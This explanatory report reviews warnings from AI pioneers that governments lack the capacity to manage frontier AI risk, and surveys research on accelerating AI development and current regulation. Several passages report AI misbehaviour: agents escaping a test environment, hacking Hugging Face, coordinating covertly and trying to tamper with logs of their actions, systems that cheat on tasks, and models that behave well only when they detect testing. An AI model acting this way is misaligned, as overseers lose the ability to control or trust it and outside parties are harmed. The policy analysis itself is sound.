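# Warnings from AI pioneers that governments are unprepared for AI risk, and the case for stronger state capacity

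## Who is warning, and what do they ask of governments?

Frontier AI means the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that run on them. A small number of companies, called developers, train these models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Since 2023, several of the scientists whose research made such models possible have warned that AI could do great harm and that governments are not ready to prevent it. Much of what they ask for is stronger state capacity, which is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. They disagree about how large the danger is, and one equally eminent colleague rejects claims of existential danger.

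### The researchers

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers. All of today's frontier models are neural networks.

Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. In the 1980s he helped establish backpropagation, the procedure that traces a network's error back through its layers so that each number in the network can be adjusted slightly to reduce the error. He won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024. He left Google in May 2023 to talk about the dangers of AI, as CBS News reported in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*. TRT World reported that same month that he was keeping his investment in Cohere, an AI company, because he saw helpful uses for the technology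 in medicine and elsewhere.

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, did early work on networks that model language. Bengio (2026) writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that he played down his colleagues' arguments for years, until ChatGPT arrived, because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design. According to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, Canada and Germany granted it 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026, so he now has an institutional stake in one of the technical remedies. He also co-chairs the International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises the United Nations.

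LeCun developed the convolutional network, the design that made computers good at recognising images. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, when he left to start his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, though some news reports still place him at Meta. When several hundred scientists called for an international regulator in October 2026, LeCun did not sign. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, this was because he thinks the recent incidents came mainly from engineering errors and do not point to an existential threat. If he is right, ordinary product safety law may deal with much of the problem, but governments would still have work to do because somebody would have to find the errors.

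Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao also appear repeatedly among those giving warnings. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the textbook from which many AI researchers learned the subject, and has become one of the most persistent advocates of legal limits on AI. Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the Turing Award in 2000 for work on the theory of computation. His support matters partly because he works in China, the main rival of the United States in AI.

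### Where a government could step in

A frontier model passes through roughly five stages, which overlap.

Training an advanced AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a town. Few firms make the chips, and the data centres are hard to hide, so a government can count the chips, control their export, or require their owners to report large uses.

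The developer then trains the network, first by having it predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and afterwards by setting it tasks and rewarding it for success, a method called reinforcement learning. Bengio thinks reinforcement learning encourages systems to pursue their goals regardless of the damage, Vesti.bg reports. At this stage a government could ask for notice of a large training run, or forbid one without official permission.

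The next stage is internal use, which outsiders easily overlook. A developer's staff may work with a model for months before the public hears of it, and may use it to help build the next one. A law that applies only to products on sale does not cover this stage.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, and either the developer or an outside body can run it. These tests can go wrong. The Romanian report *„Nașul” inteligenței artificiale avertizează* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that take actions on their own, got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The hack harmed people outside the test before any release.

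Finally, the developer releases the model, either by offering access over the internet, which it can later restrict, or by publishing the model's weights for anyone to download. Neither the developer nor a government can recall the weights once they are published.

### What state capacity consists of

A government needs expertise, information, legal authority, money and speed to use any of these openings. The approval of medicines shows what happens when one is missing.

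In 1937 a company in Tennessee sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 Americans died. The Food and Drug Administration had chemists who could identify the poison, but it had no legal power to examine a drug's safety before sale. It could seize the bottles only because they were labeled "elixir", which implied alcohol, and contained none. The next year Congress gave the agency the power to examine drugs before sale. By the late 1980s it had that authority, expert reviewers and the companies' trial data, but not enough money to hire all the reviewers it needed, and applications waited for more than two years. In 1992 Congress let it charge the companies fees, and the waiting times fell.

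Hinton has proposed a regulator for AI on this model. The comparison is useful, but a drug stays the same while the agency studies it, whereas frontier AI keeps changing during review. This is why speed is so prominent in the warnings. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Bengio wrote on his website that work on governance had to accelerate because societies need time to adapt and legislatures need time to pass laws. He repeated the concern at a summit in Geneva in 2026, saying that the technology was changing faster than the institutions responsible for it, according to GZERO Media's *Yoshua Bengio: AI is moving faster than our ability to govern it*.

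### What they are afraid of

The harms fall into three classes, and they call for different things from a state.

Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with AI, such as launching a cyberattack, spreading disinformation on a large scale or designing a pathogen. Police forces and intelligence services are familiar with this kind of problem because there is a culprit.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct. The Hugging Face breach was similar, but small and reversible. Such incidents have no human culprit in the usual sense, and much of the evidence is in the developer's own records.

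Systemic harm comes from the wide use of AI without any single user intending it. Examples include job losses, discrimination by systems that learned from biased data, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Testing individual models will not reveal most of this harm.

Bengio's emphasis has moved between these classes. In May 2023 his main concern was misuse, and in comments to the Associated Press, reported by TRT World, he discussed people who might exploit chatbots to destabilise democracies. By September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, The Straits Times described autonomous action by AI agents as the central threat in his view. He is still concerned about misuse, which he now treats as the danger that would remain if researchers solved the problem of control.

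### From a plea for attention to named powers

In the spring of 2023 the warnings contained few instructions. Hinton told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he wished he had a simple solution to push, and that he did not. Bengio asked governments and the public to take the dangers seriously. The requests since then have become more definite:

- March 2023: more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders, Bengio among them, ask developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months, as Goudarzi (2023) reports.
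- May 2023: Hinton, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and more than 350 others sign a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- May 2024: Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell and colleagues, in the journal *Science*, ask for well-funded expert bodies and for the power to license or halt the most capable models.
- September 2025: more than 200 public figures, ten Nobel laureates among them, call for enforceable international limits in the "Global Call for AI Red Lines", according to Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI*.
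- October 2025: Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others call for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it, as Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports.
- January 2026: at Davos, Bengio says that AI has no equivalent of a steering wheel or a brake; Sharma (2026), in *Godfather of AI Yoshua Bengio warns that AI 'could become' a weapon*, links the warning to the need for international regulation.
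- Second half of 2026: Hinton asks the British government to stop the development of superintelligence, as campaigners present a bill to ban it.
- 15 September 2026: Bengio asks for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards, and compares the task with the control of nuclear weapons.
- 16 September 2026: 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society ask it to tell the British government that AI is an emergency.
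- 8 October 2026: Bengio appeals to safety-minded employees to leave the frontier developers.
- 13 October 2026: Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports a letter that asks for a new international body.
- November 2026: Bengio tells CBS News that the advance towards more capable systems has to stop.

The audience for the warnings changed along with their content. The March 2023 letter was addressed to AI companies, and The Decoder judges that it had no effect on the industry's pace. Most later appeals are addressed to governments, which can compel companies to act.

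### The Royal Society letter

The letter of 16 September 2026 came from mathematicians outside the AI field. In it, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned that AI companies' race to solve famous problems could damage the discipline. On 8 September OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model, working through thousands of agents for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems for which a mathematical institute offers a million-dollar prize. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, accused OpenAI of copying an approach that he and a colleague had developed, and that OpenAI denied having seen their work. The letter was about the purpose of intellectual work and did not address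 human survival.

The fellows' letter was about human survival. Its signatories, all mathematicians, wrote to Sir Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of sciences, to express "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI". The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao, a fellow and probably the best-known living mathematician, supported the letter but could not sign it because he has worked with the industry, so he published the announcement on his blog instead. In that announcement, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) wrote that mathematicians in particular should speak up because people often dismiss talk of existential risk as hype from the companies, whereas mathematicians can see the speed of progress for themselves.

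Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* quotes the letter's argument that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models now match the top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject, with a significant chance of soon surpassing them. The signatories think it highly likely that these systems are comparably strong in other technical fields, including cybersecurity, the control of autonomous weapons, the development of biological and chemical agents, and targeted misinformation. They say one must assume that the systems are improving at a similar rate in those fields, and conclude that nobody should dismiss the warnings of former employees as hype. (Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by the end of the decade at 10 per cent.) By the time the wider public can see the situation, they warn, "it may be too late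 to act". They believe that this is an emergency and ask the Society to use its influence to convey that view to government and the media. Within about a day, the number of signatories had grown to almost 200.

The signatories are most credible on the first step, because they are qualified to judge it and have no product to sell. The inference from mathematics to other fields is weaker. A system that learns by trial and error improves fastest when it gets quick, certain feedback, as it does when a computer checks a formal proof. Breaking into a computer provides the same kind of feedback, so the inference holds fairly well for cybersecurity, and the July breach supports it. Work with pathogens depends on slow laboratory experiments, so skill in mathematics is much weaker evidence of skill there. Expertise in mathematics also doesn't qualify the signatories to estimate the odds of extinction.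 They don't claim that it does, and ask only that people take such estimates seriously.

It asks little of the state. It proposes no law, public body or power, and in that respect it is closer to the appeals of 2023 than to those around it. The request would still be a marked change of tone for the Royal Society. After the first international AI summit in 2023, the society had joined three other British academies in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, which called for thoughtful attention to both immediate effects and longer-term concerns about existential risk.

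The Straits Times reports in *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* that on 21 September, members of the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs criticised apocalyptic rhetoric about AI risks. Bengio himself asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, because anyone can respond to loud claims with loud claims of their own.

### Bengio in November 2026

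In his latest statement, a CBS News interview published as *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio says that he should have seen the most serious risks earlier. He says he now expects trouble sooner than he did before the Hugging Face breach and before Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. He thinks the companies do not know how to stop their systems from harming people. LawZero has changed its research plan to aim for results sooner.

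Bengio explains the difficulty by comparing AI systems to drivers. If drivers earn a reward for arriving early and the authorities place speed detectors along the road, the drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. Clever ones might tamper with them. Bengio says AI systems already behave well when they can tell they are being tested. A government could therefore have a law, a laboratory and access to the model, and still get a false picture of it.

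He says the urgent task is to stop the advance towards systems that nobody is sure how to control. The most pressing issue, in his view, is computing power, most of which now goes into training the next generation of models. He is therefore asking for action at the first two stages, well before release. He says the danger is not confined to the companies, because models can leak and others can copy the methods. He is less definite about the legal instrument than he was in September. He thinks the discussion of how to slow the frontier, and with what regulation and oversight, is interesting but will not begin until people understand the danger. He therefore turns to voters, who can demand action in a democracy. He also thinks that even a full technical solution would leave people free to use powerful AI against one another, and that only very strong institutions could resist the temptation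 to abuse it.

Bengio remains optimistic about governments, citing the 2020 pandemic, when states acted and coordinated without waiting a decade for an international agreement. He had made the same comparison in September. But people were already dying when most governments acted, and the mathematicians warn in their letter against waiting for that kind of proof.

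## Why do they say that existing measures offer little defence?

The pioneers set out their objection to existing measures most fully in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) grant that China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom had taken useful first steps, but argue that those steps do not match the speed of the technology or the scale of what could go wrong. Yao, Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman were among the 25 authors. They call the article a consensus paper, so it probably includes only what all of them could accept.

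### The argument in *Science*

The authors do not number their premises, but the argument rests on six:

1. AI progress may be fast, and it may come in sudden jumps. Nobody knows how long the missing abilities will take to develop, but there is no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level.
2. Developers are building autonomous systems, which pursue goals and act in the world, and they cannot yet make sure that the goals are the intended ones.
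3. Competition rewards companies, armies and governments that cut corners on safety.
4. Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but they cannot reliably show that it is safe.
5. The rules in force are often voluntary, apply in few countries, and leave out military systems and systems still in development.
6. Being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too early, because the harm could be enormous and, if people lose control of AI systems, irreversible.

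They conclude that existing governance plans "fall critically short".

The argument rules out the usual ways a society copes with a dangerous product. It can legislate after an accident, as the United States did after the poisoned elixir of 1937, but fast progress in AI leaves little time for that, and an autonomous system might cause an accident that nobody can undo. It can trust makers to protect their reputations, but this fails if the careful ones lose out to competitors. It can test the product, but a clean result proves little about an AI system. That leaves binding rules that apply while developers are still building the system, and in 2024 almost no government had any. The claim about costs makes this gap a failure, because without it a government could reasonably reply that the law always lags behind new technologies for a while.

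An earlier version of the *Science* paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, circulated in October 2023. It said that AI had no governance framework comparable to those for medicines, finance or nuclear energy. Over the next seven months several governments issued guidelines or rules, which the *Science* version called inadequate. It also went beyond the preprint's call for regulators to have access to advanced systems before deployment, asking for outside auditors on site from the start of a model's development. It added safety cases, in which a developer has to argue from evidence that its system's risks are acceptably low, and legal requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches a stated capability. Both additions are meant to persuade people who doubt that progress will be fast.

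### How the premises stand in late 2026

The 2024 article measured the speed of progress mainly by what went into the models. Each year, spending on training the largest ones was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Those figures are now dated, and researchers more often measure what the models can do. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this length at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 has doubled about every three. In 2023 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, and they now complete tasks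 that take hours or days. The evidence for fast progress is therefore strong, but there is less support for sudden progress, since Chan and colleagues describe the last few years as rapid but largely steady.

The premise about autonomy now describes existing systems. The 2024 paper acknowledged that AI systems then had limited autonomy, and gave the example of GPT-4, which people had adapted to browse the web and run chemistry experiments. By August 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. In the Hugging Face breach, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with records of their actions. The same systems still disobey instructions, cheat on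 tasks and fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. These failures make them less capable than the figures suggest, and harder to trust with the access they already have.

AI companies have a mixed record on resisting competitive pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports an outside assessment that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic may still sincerely want a slowdown, because a company that slows down alone gives up its position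 and leaves its rivals' models as dangerous as before. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers apparently agree. In July 2026 they asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP.

Developers don't necessarily skimp on safety wherever they can. Anthropic invited the outside assessors in, but it withheld much of what they found. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. Here competition limited what the public could learn, even from a company that wanted an outside check.

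The limits of testing have become clearer since 2024, and they extend to the arguments developers base on their tests. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. Six months later METR reported such an acceleration at Anthropic.

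The rules are no longer only voluntary in California, New York and the European Union, which have since adopted legal duties for frontier developers. ETV Bharat reports, however, that the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves. The claim that existing rules offer little defence holds up better. Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover developers' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what developers must measure. The European Union's AI Act also exempts systems used solely for military purposes. The law therefore mostly covers products on the market, while the warnings increasingly concern systems that have not been released.

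### The evidence dilemma

The sixth premise, that being unprepared is worse than preparing too early, is a judgement that no measurement can settle. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment that Bengio leads, describes the choice more neutrally as an evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. A government that acts early on weak evidence may entrench a useless or harmful rule, but if it waits for good evidence, it may act too late.

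The acceleration of AI research is one example. Anthropic's models began to improve faster around October 2025, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), conducted inside the company, did not appear until 5 November 2026. It states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Governments that waited for the assessment therefore got their information more than a year late and incomplete.

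The dilemma does not by itself favour early action. Early rules have drawbacks, some of which Chan and colleagues name: delayed benefits, abuse of new powers, and the possibility that a government slows every company except a favoured one. But a government can also spend money on better evidence. A duty to report imposes little burden compared with a ban and is useful whether progress is fast or slow. This is the least controversial part of the pioneers' programme, and it comes first in the paper that Hinton and Bengio helped to write in September.

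### The intelligence explosion paper

That paper, dated 28 September 2026, has 22 authors. They include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as well as Hinton and Bengio, so people who build frontier models have endorsed much of their critics' diagnosis. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. It concentrates on software because a better model can start work on its successor almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

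As AI systems get better at research, they enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. The first increase could be very large. The authors estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. Models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, so that output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, though the authors allow that this figure could be ten times too high or too low. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The calculation assumes that systems as good as top researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's, which nobody has shown.

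Whether the second step keeps going depends on how fast good ideas run out. The authors use a model from the economics of innovation, in which A is the quality of the software and E the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ is how much extra progress extra researchers bring, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software quality, A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. If r is above 1, progress accelerates because each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and if r is below 1, progress slows.

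Earlier work on three fields of AI research puts r between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the paper calculates that each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. It assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. About 17 months in, the pace would have risen tenfold, and developers would need only five weeks for advances that now take them a year.

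That figure assumes full automation, which has not happened, and no shortage of computing power or data. The three estimates of r are also very uncertain. In two of the three fields, the 90 per cent interval extends well below 1, where progress would fade. The estimates come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Chan and colleagues state all these caveats, and add that the equation must fail at the extreme because it implies infinite progress in a finite time.

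They treat diminishing returns as one of four frictions. The second is that research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training. They do not know whether experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. If so, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. After 2028, the internet will not have enough text to support even the current pace. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but biology may depend on slower and noisier feedback. They have only indirect evidence about the third friction, which is that some tasks may resist automation. Finally, training runs can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. They claim only that a coherent path to an explosion exists and is consistent with the evidence, and the evidence supports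 this modest claim.

An explosion would bring forward cures and other benefits as well as dangers. Much of the danger lies in timing. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine. As people take less part in research, they also lose the chance and the skill to notice that something is wrong, and a system with harmful goals might pass those goals on to its successors. They also have a political worry, which is that checks on power between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink the rest.

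The paper ends by warning that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Progress would move faster than ordinary policymaking, so governments would have to prepare beforehand and act as evidence comes in. In the paper's central calculation, about a year and a half would still pass between full automation and the tenfold pace. That is very little time for a treaty, but it might be enough for an emergency law if somebody outside the companies notices that the explosion has begun.

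They therefore set three priorities for governments. The first is to track how far companies have automated AI research, through standard indicators reported to authorities and auditors. The second is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, such as limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and tools for verifying international agreements. The third is to prepare society to adapt, with emergency plans and defences against AI-designed pathogens. The wording is more cautious than in 2024, when the *Science* paper said governments "must be prepared to license" the most capable systems. The later paper mostly lists things that policymakers should consider, perhaps because its authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

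### How fast is AI research accelerating?

Five weeks after that paper, METR supplied some of the evidence the paper had called for. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that on well-defined tasks the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own benchmark index gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but called that figure very uncertain too.

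The factor could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from a little-known news site, adds that other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The factor could also be too low if companies automate more kinds of research task. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its latest model let them work up to twelve times faster, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

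Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration in AI progress becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Someone who looks only at released models can still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress has not changed. A public body that thoroughly tested every product on the market could therefore have missed the acceleration.

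A company can speed up, however, without its progress becoming self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and calculates that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that level, the feedback from better models to faster research is too weak to sustain itself, because new ideas get harder to find faster than the models help people to find them. The feedback seems to be getting stronger, and the paper does not rule out that it will reach the 15 per cent threshold soon.

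Both results can be true, since AI may have doubled Anthropic's pace while the company still has to hire people and buy chips to sustain it. Cunningham and colleagues call their figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, the kind of evidence METR distrusts. It also dates from 15 September, before METR published. Even so, it is the best available reason not to treat a doubled pace as the start of an explosion. IFP reaches a similar position on different grounds. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but says people understand much less about how far this would accelerate capabilities and what risks would follow. It still thinks some preparation is justified.

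Forecasters have shifted their views much further than the economists. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a group known for its AI 2027 scenario, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Eleven months later, after METR's report, the group's forecasters all thought that a superhuman AI researcher, a system able to take over AI research, would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. One of them, Eli Lifland, had until then expected it around 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the update in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected a fairly gradual take-off, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term,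 according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

These people follow the subject closely, and several have, to their credit, publicly changed their minds when the evidence changed. But their estimates have shifted by years in both directions within twelve months, so a legislature cannot base a timetable on them.

Others expect the world outside the laboratory to slow AI's effects. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, pointed early in 2026 to the enormous inertia that will delay full social change, as reported in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. This is a good argument about job losses and other systemic harm, which depend on millions of organisations adopting AI. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to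 wait for anybody to adopt them.

### If progress turns out to be slow

Most of the argument in *Science* would hold even if AI progressed slowly. Competition between developers, weak tests and gaps in the law do not depend on any forecast, and the systems of 2026 have already caused harm outside a test environment. Slow progress would make the problem much less urgent, because legislatures could learn from small accidents before large ones happened. "Critically short" would then mean only an ordinary lag that governments could make up over several legislative sessions.

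Bengio and colleagues answer sceptics by proposing that governments write requirements that tighten automatically if AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows, so that people who disagree about the future can agree on the rule. Safety cases work in a similar way, because developers can more easily show that a less capable system is safe. This approach answers the objection that strict rules would punish an industry for dangers that never arrive. But governments still have to hire the experts and write the rules before they know whether they will need them.

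The proposal also relies on someone being able to tell when a model has reached the threshold, yet Bengio and colleagues start from the premise that tests can miss dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy already contains a similar trigger. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market launch in November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher giving her personal view, thinks that the company has already crossed it. METR's own range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, with the threshold in the middle. Bengio and colleagues foresaw the difficulty and asked for large safety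 margins wherever a decision depends on a model staying below a limit. With a large margin, though, strict rules would sometimes apply to harmless models, and if progress is slow that could go on for years.

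## What have governments done so far, and why not more?

Governments now rely on both binding rules, which carry legal penalties for breach, and voluntary commitments, which are promises that developers are not legally required to keep. The table compares the main measures as of December 2026.

| Measure | Binding? | Whom it covers | Stage of a model's life | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
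| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | No | Models with advanced hacking skills | Up to 30 days before outside partners get access | National Security Agency and other federal bodies | None |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | No | Six companies that signed | Training and release | Company staff, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |
| Super Intelligence Force's reporting demand, 9 October 2026 | Officials say so | All AI companies | After an incident | The Force | None stated |
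| California's frontier AI law | Yes | Models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million | Mainly release, with some reporting on internal use | State emergency office, attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Mainly release | New office in the financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
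| Illinois's law on AI in employment | Yes | Employers | Use in hiring, promotion and dismissal | State human rights department, courts | Damages and civil penalties |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | From entry to the market | European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
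| UK testing by the AI Security Institute | No | Developers that agree | Mainly before release | The Institute | None |
| China's rules on generative AI | Yes | Services offered to the public in China | Before and after public launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | Fines under other laws, suspension of the service |

### The US government

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. His June 2026 order revives part of the idea but makes it voluntary.

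Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also defends secret government networks, uses a classified test to decide which models have advanced hacking skills. The developer of such a model may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, but no law requires the developer to offer any time.

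The test covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The order also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. That clause limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still require licences by law.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. PPC Land, citing a consultant, reports that Trump postponed signing that version after industry objections, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also describes the cut from 90 days to a month. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order, according to Newsday, while Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed it but complained that the administration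 was rebuilding something it had hastily dismantled.

Trump's executive order on government review of AI models is his first to give the federal government a role in assessing the security capabilities of advanced AI before release, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Taft expects that taking part in these reviews may become an industry norm. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has, because the agencies did not publish the framework they designed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to release it.

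The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more kinds of risk. Each signatory promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of all three. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass very different audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as an invitation to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

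Hinton ridiculed the idea of self-policing in a Guardian interview published on 3 November. He said oil and asbestos companies would have liked it too, and tobacco companies would have printed their health warnings in tiny dark grey letters on black. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reports these remarks. The insult in its headline is also Hinton's, so he is hardly a neutral judge of Trump. But Amodei of Anthropic, a signatory, shares his doubt about self-policing. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

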